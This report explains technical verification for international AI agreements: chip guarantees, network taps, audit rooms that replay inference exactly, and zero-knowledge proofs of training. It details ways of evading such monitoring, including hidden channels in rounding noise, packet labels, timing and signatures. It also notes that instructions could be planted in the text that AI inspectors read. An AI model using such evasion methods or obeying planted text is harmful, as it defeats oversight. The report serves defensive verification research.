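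*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable than one based on blocking. A state that discovers the other side cheating can abandon its own limits immediately. With blocking, a state that had secretly learned to defeat the controls could build a longer lead while its rival's chips remained locked.

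For a compute cap, reporting seems the better choice as long as the reports come quickly enough. The 10,000 chips in the example would need about 289 days to reach 10^26 operations, so monthly reports would give plenty of warning. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need only 29 days, so the reports would have to be more frequent. Another option is a compromise that Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment, in which the owner locks its own chips to a rule for a fixed period and other states can verify that it has done so.

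The parties also have to decide who can change the rules. A guarantee processor could accept an update only if a required number of parties, such as four out of five, had signed it. *International Security Applications* expects major states to demand a veto. To keep everyone on the current rules, each version could expire after about three months, and chips without a new version would stop working. A state with a veto could then shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next update. Letting any single state extend the old version would remove this threat, but a state could then agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring a majority for extensions would make that harder, though a majority could still work together to keep extending the old rules.

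Remote blocking could also be used as a weapon. If chips needed regular permits from a foreign government, that government could withhold them during a crisis. Designers could require several states to agree before anyone's chips stopped, or guarantee that small clusters and approved models would always keep running. But if the permanent rules behind such a guarantee had a flaw, nobody could force owners to repair it. Permits can reach air-gapped military networks through a one-way link, but defence ministries would have the strongest reasons to refuse them. A treaty that only needs evidence of compliance can avoid the danger by leaving out blocking.

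### Whether rivals could trust the equipment

Researchers have repeatedly found ways around the security features of commercial chips, and a state that controls the building would have more time and money to do the same. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that a treaty needs tamper-evident equipment, as in nuclear inspections, rather than absolute protection. This approach suits a compute cap because a Prover would have to tamper with many chips. If it had altered 1,000 out of 10,000 and inspectors examined 50 at random, they would have a 99.5% chance of picking at least one altered chip. Tamper evidence is less suited to preventing the theft of weights, since a thief might need to open only one enclosure.

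Publishing the guarantee processor's design would reduce the need to trust its vendor, but the factory could still make a device that differs from the design. *International Security Applications* proposes that inspectors watch production and take apart a random sample of finished devices. Testing one device in 1,000 would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered ones, provided the tests could detect the alteration. The two sides could also each supply a guarantee processor and require both to give the same answer. They would still need to trust the part that compares the answers and the enclosure around it. The paper suggests nested enclosures, one from each side.

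Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that guarantee processors could be ready in two to four years if they were easy to add to existing machines. If manufacturers had to build them into new chips, those chips would take roughly four to eight years to displace the old ones in frontier development. Replacing insecure chips sooner would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has the equivalent of several times that many.

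Petrie and Aarne think the protection in today's chips may be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to defeat that protection. Between rival states, it could serve as a stopgap alongside inspections and intelligence. A state that will not accept evidence from its rival's chips needs a check that does not depend on a chip both sides trust.

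## Computing the verdict without a chip both sides trust

Neither rival can show the other that a complex chip has no hidden function. Researchers have sabotaged chips by altering only the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. This adds no circuitry and is very hard to detect, even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, but Cankaya notes that they have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

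Two designs from 2026 are intended to work without a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues published a gateway for recording a data centre's traffic in April, and Cankaya outlined a complete system in June. Each side relies only on its own processors, and both sides inspect the glass, cabling and enclosures between them.

### The parts both sides can inspect

A passive splitter turns one beam of light into two. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two optical fibres, so that light entering one leaves through both. The splitter contains no electronics to sabotage, and an inspector can examine it with a microscope. When one side's device sends a message through it, the other side gets an identical copy.

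A one-way link carries data into a device without giving the device a way to reply. The sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. An optical isolator between them blocks light travelling backwards. The Prover can add splitters to watch for any light going the wrong way. Cankaya wants all these parts to be easy to swap, so that either side can send one to a laboratory at very short notice.

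Splitters also copy anything hidden in the light. A rigged device could add a hidden message to a correct one by slightly varying the timing or wavelength of its pulses. The Prover therefore receives the Verifier's outgoing signal on its own equipment, converts it to electrical bits and sends those bits out again as new light, in batches or at random times. This removes the hidden message but also lets the Prover change the real one, so another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the Verifier's device for comparison.

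### Recording a request

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot whether a clause in a lease is legal. The chatbot runs on a few hundred AI chips in a sealed-off part of a data centre, connected to the outside only by monitored cables. The Prover's equipment decrypts the customer's request and passes it through a gateway that contains the Verifier's network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable without changing it. The chips' 120-token answer leaves through the same gateway.

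The tap hashes the traffic as it passes. It is a fixed circuit with no software to reprogram, and it cannot detect where one message ends and the next begins. If it hashes every 150 packets together and each packet carries one token, the first hash covers the whole answer about the lease and the first 30 tokens of somebody else's answer. A device that the Verifier supplied has now handled the customer's text, so the Prover must make sure that only the hash gets out.

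The tap sends the hash over a fibre fitted with the splitters and re-emission equipment. The Prover computes the same hash from its own copy of the traffic. If the tap had sent a fragment of the model's weights instead, the two values would differ. Both sides record when the hash arrives instead of having the tap send a time stamp, because the last digits of a very precise time could carry hidden data.

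The Verifier now has a hash and its time of arrival. It cannot tell from these whether the traffic was legal advice, computer code or a file transfer. However, if every hash covers a fixed number of packets, a busy day will produce more hashes than a quiet one, so the Verifier could count them to learn how much the site is being used. Making one hash per fixed time interval would hide this.

The Verifier might also guess short contents by hashing every possibility. Chatbots often send their answers one token at a time, from a vocabulary of only about 200,000 tokens. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about 100 packets together.

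The Prover stores the plain traffic on site, along with a manifest listing which hashes belong to which request. For a site with 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this takes at most 1,260 petabytes of storage a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of what such a data centre costs. The Prover can also give the Verifier a public version of the manifest with only broad labels, such as "prompt completion" or "file download". These labels help the Verifier choose what to check, and the audit room can later test whether they are true.

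### Opening the record

Some weeks later, the Verifier picks a batch of hashes at random, which happens to include the one that covers the lease. It sends its selection over a one-way link into the audit room on the Prover's site. The Prover learns which records the Verifier chose, but because the choice is random, it doesn't reveal what the Verifier suspects.

The Prover then supplies the stored traffic, the model's weights and the settings it used. The room holds at least three independent computers: one that the Prover trusts, one that the Verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. They come from separate supply chains and share as little software as possible, so that a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all. Splitters send the same data to each computer. Cankaya thinks the installation could fit in three server racks, which would make it much easier to guard than a data centre.

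Each computer then works through the same checks:

1. It hashes the supplied traffic and compares the result with the hash the Verifier received.
2. It reassembles the request and the answer, and checks them against the manifest.
3. It runs the model on the request again to see whether it gets the recorded answer.
4. It screens the work for compliance, for example by checking that the model is on the approved list and that the answer does not serve a forbidden purpose.

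Finally, the computers compare their verdicts. A verdict leaves the room only if they agree. It then passes through the Prover's re-emission equipment and a splitter that lets both parties see what went out. If nothing is wrong, the message may contain only the hashes that the Verifier asked about. The Verifier learns that permitted work produced that traffic, but not what the lease said, who asked about it, what the chatbot answered or anything about the model's weights. If the computers find a violation, the message can identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

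The check can also end early. If the Prover cannot produce data that match the hash, it fails the check. If the model gives a different answer the second time, the Prover may have lied about its settings or a machine may have malfunctioned, so the two sides investigate. They also investigate if the computers disagree, in which case there is no verdict, though deliberately causing a disagreement can leak a little information. With only two computers, a cheating Prover could make its own machine disagree whenever the check found a violation, then blame the Verifier's machine. A third computer makes it easier to identify the faulty one.

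To rerun a large model quickly, each side would use a small trusted device to control ordinary AI chips. The device sends the chips the request but withholds the recorded answer, then compares their output with that answer itself. A sabotaged chip therefore cannot just copy the recorded answer. A Prover that had sabotaged the chip might still hide a false answer in the request for the chip to read. Using chips from several manufacturers would make this harder, because the same trick would have to work on all of them.

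### Replaying a calculation exactly

The audit room depends on getting the same answer twice, but computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, each 4 disappears in the rounding and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests they are processing together. Two runs of the same computation can therefore give slightly different numbers, and sometimes different words, even if neither side cheats.

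One solution is to tolerate small differences. *DiFR* (2025) describes a statistical test of whether the differences look like harmless numerical noise or like a different model, precision or setting. But a Prover could hide messages within the tolerated differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token can escape such a check. A site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

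Exact replay would close this gap. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran widely used, unmodified inference software on NVIDIA chips and got identical results, down to the last bit, whenever the conditions were the same. The Prover has to record five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how it divided the model among the chips
- the software versions
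- the batch size, meaning the number of requests processed together at each step

Only the batch size changes while the model runs, and recording it takes one whole number per step. The exceptions were a few programs that add numbers in whatever order the parallel calculations finish.

The Verifier does not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates how several types of NVIDIA chip round their results. In one test on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, all 71 million intermediate values matched. Cankaya estimates that replaying 3,200 average-length requests a day on a model with 100 billion active parameters would take about three server processors at normal efficiency. Imitating another chip is slow, so the real number is probably 30 or more. That is still very few machines, and a state could use processors it already trusts.

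Rounding can also expose undeclared requests, because adding them to a batch usually changes the last digits of the declared answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software for its V4 model that gives the same answer whatever the batch size. This makes replay simpler but removes this way of detecting hidden work. Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require software whose rounding does depend on the batch size, so that the Verifier can check the batch size.

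These results cover only inference on NVIDIA chips. The imitation program also handles only models that use the whole network for every token, and most frontier models use only part of it for each token. Cankaya expects the method to extend to these models because they need no new kinds of arithmetic.

### What a clean sample proves

The audit room can replay only a tiny share of a large site's work, so the Verifier relies on the sampling formula from the first section. If a fraction *p* of the records breaks the rules, *n* random checks will find at least one violation with probability

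1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose 300 checks all come back clean. If 1% of the records broke the rules, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The Verifier can therefore be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the records break the rules. For *n* clean checks, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

These limits are the same for a site of any size, but the number of violations that could go unnoticed grows with the site. The last column of this table uses Cankaya's example of 200,000 chips serving 17 billion requests a day.

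| Clean checks | Upper limit on violations, with 95% confidence | Forbidden requests a day within that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | About 170 million |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | About 17 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 5 million |

Seventeen million forbidden requests a day would be enough for a propaganda campaign, but the Verifier's checks accumulate. At 3,000 a day, it would have 90,000 after a month and could limit a steady violation to about 0.003% of requests, or 570,000 a day.

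The formula assumes that a check detects every violation it examines. If it detects only a fraction *d* of them, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − *dp*)^*n*. With *d* at 10%, 3,000 clean checks would put the upper limit on violations at 1% instead of 0.1%. Exact replay should nearly always expose a substituted model, but software looking for disguised propaganda could miss most of it, and the Verifier cannot calculate a limit without knowing how much the software misses.

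The formula also assumes that the record includes every piece of work. Taps at the edge of a site record only what enters and leaves, so they would not capture a secret job whose results stay inside. Such a job would be of limited use to the Prover, because answers to customers from a secretly trained model would leave through the tap and fail the replay. But the Prover might find another way to get the results out.

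The labels on network packets offer one such route because they include numbers that the sender can choose freely. By choosing between 5000 and 5001 on each of 1,000 connections a second, a sender could transmit about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway in Cankaya and colleagues' design overwrites these numbers with random ones. So that neither side can control the random numbers, each commits to a string of bits before seeing the other's. Both sides then reveal their strings, and the gateway combines them by writing 1 wherever they differ and 0 elsewhere. If the Prover's string is 1011 and the Verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101.

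A Prover could also leak data through radio signals or the power lines. Cankaya thinks filters, enclosures and jamming could realistically keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a yes-or-no answer about whether an experiment worked would take an instant. The defences would therefore stop the theft of a secretly trained model much more reliably than secret research.

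The Verifier could look for secret jobs inside the site by filling the machines' memory with random data, leaving no room for anything else, then asking for random pieces of it and timing the replies. A server reads its own memory in about a tenth of a microsecond but needs one or two microseconds to fetch data from another server. Filling the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take hours. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such a test can tell one server's memory from another's over a network. None of these methods would help with a data centre that the Prover has not declared.

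### What engineers have built so far

The gateway is the closest to working hardware. The German stock exchange already uses 60 commercial devices to copy and time-stamp its traffic, and researchers have programmed a network switch to clean up packet labels. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their gateway only in software, at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. They expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Nobody has yet settled how to power the equipment securely, or how it should raise an alarm that a hostile state cannot block.

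Training is harder to monitor than inference. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange corrections to the weights over cables inside the site, and a tap at the edge misses this traffic. The Verifier could treat the whole training cluster as one sealed unit or tap the internal cables. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that internal taps would cost about 0.2% to 1.5% as much as the data centre, compared with less than 0.01% for taps at the edge. The internal cables carry so much data that the taps would probably have to sample it. Each splitter also diverts some of the light, and engineers do not yet know whether the fastest links would still work with the rest. Many of the shortest links are copper, and splitters cannot copy their signals.

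Exact replay of training is untested. Some training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order, so a replay may not match the original exactly. Software that fixes the order exists, and some frontier developers already prefer it. The amount of computing may be manageable. If a run uses 10,000 chips and each training step takes 10 seconds, a rack of 72 similar chips could repeat one step in about 23 minutes, and 300 randomly chosen steps in about five days. This assumes the rack can reproduce the original order of additions.

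Automated judgement of content is the least mature part. Checking whether a model is on an approved list is straightforward, but deciding whether an answer belongs to a covert influence campaign requires judgement. Cankaya describes early experiments in which AI systems act as inspectors. In one, a version of Anthropic's Claude classified a site's work as training or inference from its power and activity measurements. In another, an AI auditor read private files and could reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A Prover could hide instructions in the text an inspector examines, and nobody has shown that such inspectors can withstand a state trying to fool them. Keeping the records helps somewhat, because the parties can run better software on them years later, and a cheat has to guess what that software will detect.

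Few people work on this. In 2026, about 40 met for two days in Berkeley at a workshop initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that they mostly agreed on what to build first: add-on devices outside the chips, and a separate group of computers with strict limits on what can leave it. They also discussed a possible conflict with the strictest security standards for AI companies, which concern encrypted traffic. One way around this is the gateway design, in which the tap hashes encrypted traffic and the Prover keeps the keys for use in the audit room. The participants did not agree on how much a working system would change political leaders' decisions.

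They also found that China had essentially no researchers working on verification for AI treaties. This is a serious gap for a design that requires each side to build and trust its own equipment. China could not rely on an American-made tap in an American data centre, so its own engineers would have to make one.

Interest is growing, at least in the United States. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a May meeting on verifying AI development held by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. Two projects have moved on to hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the engineering firm's pilot, which combines network taps with the DiFR test on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing is running a testbed on H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results,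 including the failures.

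## Proving compliance with zero-knowledge proofs

The audit room requires the Prover to let computers trusted by the Verifier and a third party handle its weights and traffic. With a zero-knowledge proof, the Prover could do all the secret work on its own machines and send the Verifier only a file, which the Verifier would check on its own computers. For a cap on training, the file would prove a statement such as "I know weights, data and code that match these commitments, and the run used fewer than 10^26 operations".

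The difficulty is the amount of computing it takes to produce the proof.

### Checking a calculation without seeing it

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying tables of numbers, and checking such a product takes much less work than computing it. Suppose table A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), table B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the Prover claims that their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The Verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2. Multiplying B by them gives 17 and 23, and multiplying A by that result gives 63 and 143. Multiplying C by 1 and 2 also gives 63 and 143, so the claim passes. If the Prover had written 51 instead of 50, C would have given 63 and 145. For tables with 16,384 rows and columns, this check takes about 5,500 times fewer multiplications than computing the product.

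In this simple version, the Verifier sees all three tables. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a proof system can hide them. The Prover turns each table into a polynomial and commits to it. The polynomial is a formula that gives the table's entries at certain points and can also be evaluated at any other point. Two different polynomials agree at very few points, so if the Prover has changed even one entry, a check at a random point will almost certainly reveal the change.

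The check starts with a claim about the model's output and replaces it with a claim about one random point in the layer before. It repeats this layer by layer until the only claims left are about the known input and single points in the committed tables. The Prover proves these using the commitments. It masks its messages with random numbers, so the Verifier learns nothing about the weights. The Prover can also generate the Verifier's random choices by hashing its own messages, which turns the exchange into one file.

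### Why proving a training run looked impossible

Research on zero-knowledge machine learning, which applies these proofs to neural networks, began with small models. A system called ZKML took about an hour to prove one output of a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang). The system in *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through the much larger Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters. The proof was 188 kilobytes, and the Verifier could check it in about 4 seconds. But Sun, Li and Zhang thought the complexity of training could make proofs of it impractical.

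Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a whole training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

Part of the problem is that proof systems and AI chips use different arithmetic. Proof systems need exact results, so they calculate with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours do on a clock. AI chips use floating-point numbers, which are rounded. The two sides of the table check add numbers in different orders, so the rounding differences that complicate replay would also make this check reject honest results.

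To build the proof, designers convert the model to whole numbers, so the proof describes a slightly different calculation from the one the chips did. For inference, a company can solve this by serving the whole-number model to its customers. But a training run repeated in whole numbers would end with different weights, so a proof of it would not show what the chips did in the original run.

These systems are also slow because they prove every training step. University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning* reports that proving each update takes about one minute for a network with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 100,000 updates would take about 69 days, and Llama 3.1 405B is about 40,000 times larger than that network.

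Many systems also reveal the model's architecture. They convert the model into a fixed list of equations, which the Verifier has to know to check the proof. The list shows how many layers the model has, how wide they are and how they connect. Sun et al. and Liang et al. both assume the architecture is already public. This is reasonable for an openly published model, but a company with a closed model would reveal one of the secrets the proof was supposed to protect.

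### Faster proofs of inference in 2026

Proofs of inference have become much faster to generate. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured zkLLM at 47.8 seconds for 2,048 tokens on a 7-billion-parameter model, while Sun and colleagues had reported 620 seconds for a model of that size. The comparison is rough because the hardware and software versions differ. The 47.8-second proof still took 249 times as long as running the model without a proof.

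*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that reduced that ratio to between 41 and 50 for the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. The provider has to serve a whole-number version of the model, whose most likely next token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions in a test text. For two related models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic.

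However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that they would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, which a Verifier making 3,000 checks a day would reach in a week. Sable is therefore suitable for open models but not for most treaty checks.

Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it proves inference on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. Its designers proved the protocol's security properties in the proof checker Lean, but they have tested the software that runs it rather than proving it correct. A Prover would want to examine that software closely, because a programming error could expose the weights even if the mathematics is right. By default, each proof covers only the next token after a 1,024-token passage. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes zero-knowledge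 proofs of full replies.

Liang and colleagues show how a developer can prove a model's test score. The developer first commits to the weights, the auditor then reveals the test, and the developer proves the score. This could support a treaty rule about capabilities, since the developer cannot change the model after seeing the questions. But because the developer sees the questions, the auditor could not use the method for a test that contains dangerous biological knowledge. A score also does not show how much computing went into training.

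| System | Model and task | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Sun and colleagues | Llama 2 13B, 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds on one A100 | Yes |
| Sable, Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 | No |
| FlashProve, described by Solberg | Llama 4 Maverick, next token after 1,024 | About 9 seconds each on one H100, in batches of 24 | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT, Liang and colleagues | 13B model, score on 512 tokens | 131 seconds on one A100, for the main operations only | Yes, in the full design |

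The zkLLMPoT time is a sum of estimates for separate operations, based on measurements that used made-up numbers, so it is weaker evidence than a timed proof of a real model.

### What 300 sampled proofs would show

Even at Sable's ratio, a site with 200,000 chips would need another 8 to 10 million similar chips to prove all its work. Sampling makes the cost manageable. Using zkLLM's original figure, 300 proofs would take

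300 × 803 seconds = 240,900 seconds, or about 67 chip-hours.

At $2 an hour, that is about $134. If the Verifier chose the passes at random and every proof succeeded, it would have about 95% confidence that the committed model produced at least 99% of the recorded passes, the same assurance as 300 clean checks in an audit room would give.

This proof would be useful evidence that a company is following a rule to serve only approved models. It would not show that the company had recorded every pass, so the Verifier would still need an independent record from network taps. It also would not show that the answers served a permitted purpose, because the proof covers only how the model calculated them.

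A zkLLM proof also would not show that a training run stayed under a limit. It proves that a model turned an input into an output, but training also involves calculating and applying changes to each weight. The example also uses a 13-billion-parameter model with a public architecture, much smaller than a frontier model.

Other researchers reduce the computation needed by sampling within a single pass. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, commit to a record of the calculation and open entries along randomly chosen paths through it. On Llama-2-7B, this cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the calculations in randomly chosen layers and extends this approach to a 70-billion-parameter model, although that result comes from a single run.

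### A protocol for proving training

In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed applying sampling to a whole training run. Their protocol has five stages:

1. Before training, the Prover publishes commitments to its data, its initial weights and a private description of the architecture and training procedure.
2. The Verifier picks random items from the committed data. The Prover runs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the description.
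3. During training, the Prover publishes hashes of six tables from every layer at every step, linked in a chain so that it cannot rewrite them later.
4. Taps on the cables between servers independently hash the traffic.
5. After the chain is complete, the Verifier reveals a random number that it committed to before training. This number determines which steps, layers and table entries the Prover has to prove.

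To commit to a table, the Prover hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. The Prover can later use a chain of about 30 hashes to prove that a particular entry belongs to a table of a billion entries.

When challenged, the Prover loads the stored weights and repeats the step on its own chips. The proof confirms only that sampled results match the published hashes and follow from their inputs, without running the step again. It splits each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, which are all whole numbers, and checks that the chip rounded correctly. This takes about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition, but the proof describes the calculation the chips did.

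Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking every entry in one step of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 5.5 × 10^18 equations. Checking 4,605 random entries in most tables reduces the number of equations to 2.6 × 10^13. If 1% of a table's entries were false, the chance of missing all of them would be about 1 in 10^20. They expect proving a full step to take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost $14,000. A challenge to a single operation would cost at most about $12.

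The protocol keeps the architecture private by using a general checking program that reads the private description as a secret input. The program's code is public, but it reveals nothing about a particular model because the same program works for any model the protocol covers. The proof shows that the description matches its commitment and that the program accepted the sampled calculations. The Verifier can still learn the number of layers and training steps by counting the published hashes.

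For a compute cap, each proof would add the step's operations to a running total and confirm that the total was below the limit. The Prover might try to hide a larger model, but the committed weight tables would have the wrong shape. If it ran extra steps, the taps would record more exchanges between servers than it had declared. If it used *a* times as much data as it declared, *q* random checks would catch it with probability

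1 − *a*^(−*q*).

Two checks would therefore catch a tenfold excess 99% of the time, and seven would do the same for a doubling.

The basic protocol does not prove that the initial weights were untrained. A Prover could start from a model that had already used most of the permitted compute and restart the count at zero. A treaty with a compute cap would therefore need an extension that checks where the initial weights came from. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention one, but have not finished specifying it.

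The taps also reintroduce some of the hardware that a proof was supposed to make unnecessary. Without them, the Prover could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. In the strongest version, the Verifier owns the taps, and each one mixes a secret key into its hashes so that the Verifier cannot check a guess about the traffic by hashing it. This works only if the key stays hidden from the Verifier, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume without showing how to guarantee it. A network card that attests to its software could replace the tap and would be easier to install, but the Verifier would have to trust the card's maker.

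### What the estimates depend on

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the protocol would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Answering the challenges would add only about $326,000. These are projections, because nobody has run the full protocol.

Most of the overhead comes from making the chips add numbers in a fixed order so that the Prover can repeat a step exactly. Fixing the order slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. Frontier developers often also split individual layers across chips, and the available settings that fix the order for the resulting traffic reduce the connection's speed by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think custom software could avoid most of this loss, but it does not exist yet.

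The Prover also needs to store old weights. Each copy would take 810 gigabytes, so the last 100 steps would need 81 terabytes. That is affordable, but to let a Verifier challenge any step in the run, the Prover would have to store much more, or recreate old steps exactly from occasional saved copies.

They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. This depends on progress with thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights, which no one has done for a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic. They acknowledge that failure here would force them to redesign the protocol. They contrast the 36 months with six to ten years for specialised verification chips, although Petrie and Aarne estimated only two to four years for guarantee processors that are easy to add to existing machines.

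Hardware errors could also make an honest Prover look dishonest. A training run of 10 million chip-hours might contain 100 to 1,000 silent errors, in which a chip gives a wrong result without reporting a fault. The protocol cannot yet distinguish these from small deliberate changes.

Sampling can easily miss rare violations. With 1,000 random checks on a run of 100,000 steps, a verifier would miss a single false step 99% of the time. That could matter for a rule against training on even a small amount of forbidden data.

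The most serious limitation for a treaty is what the protocol leaves out:

- **Mixture-of-experts models** send each token through only part of the network. The Prover would also have to commit to which part handled each token.
- **Reinforcement learning** would require the proof to cover how the model produced its attempts and how the developer scored them.
- **Training across several sites** would require matching records from taps on links that different parties control.

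Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard these as additions to the design, and FlashProve's results suggest that mixture-of-experts models are not a fundamental obstacle to proofs of inference. But most frontier models now use this architecture, and developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so the current design would not cover most of the training that negotiators would want to limit. If they needed a check sooner, they could use sampled proofs for inference when a Prover refused to let the Verifier's computers handle its weights. For training, they would have to rely on replay in an audit room, which is also untested.

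## Limiting what verdicts and failed checks reveal

Even an audit room or a zero-knowledge proof gives the Verifier an answer, and that answer reveals information whenever the Verifier could not have predicted it. A hostile Verifier may also choose revealing questions, deliberately disrupt checks or hide data in the way a message is formatted. Some information will always leak, so the parties have to agree on how much is acceptable. They also have to plan for failed checks, because the quickest way to explain a failure is to open the secret records.

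### Four ways for information to escape

The Verifier learns more from a failed check than from an expected verdict of "compliant". If the message identifies suspicious hashes, as in Cankaya's design, their arrival times also show when the work took place.

A Verifier can learn private details by choosing its questions well, even if each answer is a single word. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes an AI auditor that reads private files inside a confidential-computing environment and answers the Verifier's questions with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", without explanation. But the Verifier could ask whether the first bit of a secret key is 1, then repeat the question for each remaining bit until it had the whole key. A Verifier with a good guess needs fewer questions. When Rowstron had the system examine its own code, the Verifier's software already had a draft of the paper,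 and with ten questions it confirmed that the private files recorded a running time of exactly 3,386 seconds for one test.

A hostile Verifier can also use faults as signals. Because the audit room withholds its verdict when the computers disagree, the Verifier could rig its computer to give a wrong result whenever a record mentioned a particular weapon, and learn of the mention from the missing verdict. Cankaya counts one bit leaked per fault, but a fault can leak more if the Verifier sees which check failed. If the computer can spoil at most one of 300 checks in a day, there are 301 possible signals, including no fault, which is log₂ 301 ≈ 8.2 bits.

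The timing and form of a message can carry data too. If an answer can arrive at any second within 20 minutes, its timing can carry log₂ 1,200 ≈ 10.2 bits, about five times as much as the answer itself. Rowstron suggests making the response time constant. The auditor's filter also lets through only the four permitted words, in lower case, which prevents signalling with capital letters.

Even a digital signature can hide data. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes an American proposal from the Carter years to move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos. A Soviet sensor in each silo would send a signed, one-bit message saying whether a missile was there, so that Moscow could count the missiles without locating them. Ten bits hidden in the signature would be enough to identify the silo, because ten bits have 1,024 possible values.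 Some signature methods use a fresh random number each time, so a sensor could try about 1,000 numbers until the signature contained the ten bits identifying its silo.

Simmons showed in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that a subliminal channel could be as hard to detect as the underlying cipher is to break. The remedy is a method that allows only one valid signature for each message. The history is less certain. Simmons wrote the story down about 20 years later, according to the blog post *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), and one of the blog's readers doubts the details about the missiles.

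### A budget for a year of answers

Four possible answers release at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Rowstron limits a session to about 40 questions, or 80 bits. If a treaty used the same four answers for 300 audits a day, the most they could release in a year would be

300 × 2 × 365 = 219,000 bits, or about 27 kilobytes.

A model with 405 billion 16-bit parameters contains about 6.5 × 10^12 bits. Copying it out through the verdicts would take about 30 million years.

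Baker and colleagues warn that outputs measured in kilobytes could still leak smaller secrets, such as algorithms or small amounts of training or user data. Rowstron argues that the 80-bit limit prevents a 256-bit key from leaking, but this is true only of a single session. At one bit per question, seven sessions would be enough to leak the key, so the limit has to cover all sessions together.

Honest audits would use very little of the 600-bit daily budget. If 999 answers in 1,000 are "true", each answer carries about 0.01 bits on average, so 300 audits a day release about 3 bits. A hostile auditor would have to give all four answers equally often to use the full budget, which the Prover would notice immediately.

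*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) tests a system that tracks how much its answers could reveal about private documents, and recommends setting a budget for this according to the inference risk the data's owner accepts. For a secret code with a million possible values, a budget of about 6 bits capped the chance of disclosure at 34%. A budget of about 23 bits guaranteed nothing, because the whole code contains only 20 bits. The code was never disclosed in the tests under either budget. Cankaya warns that in an audit room "even single-digit bits of leakage can be consequential", and leaves open how much leakage from faults and retries is acceptable.

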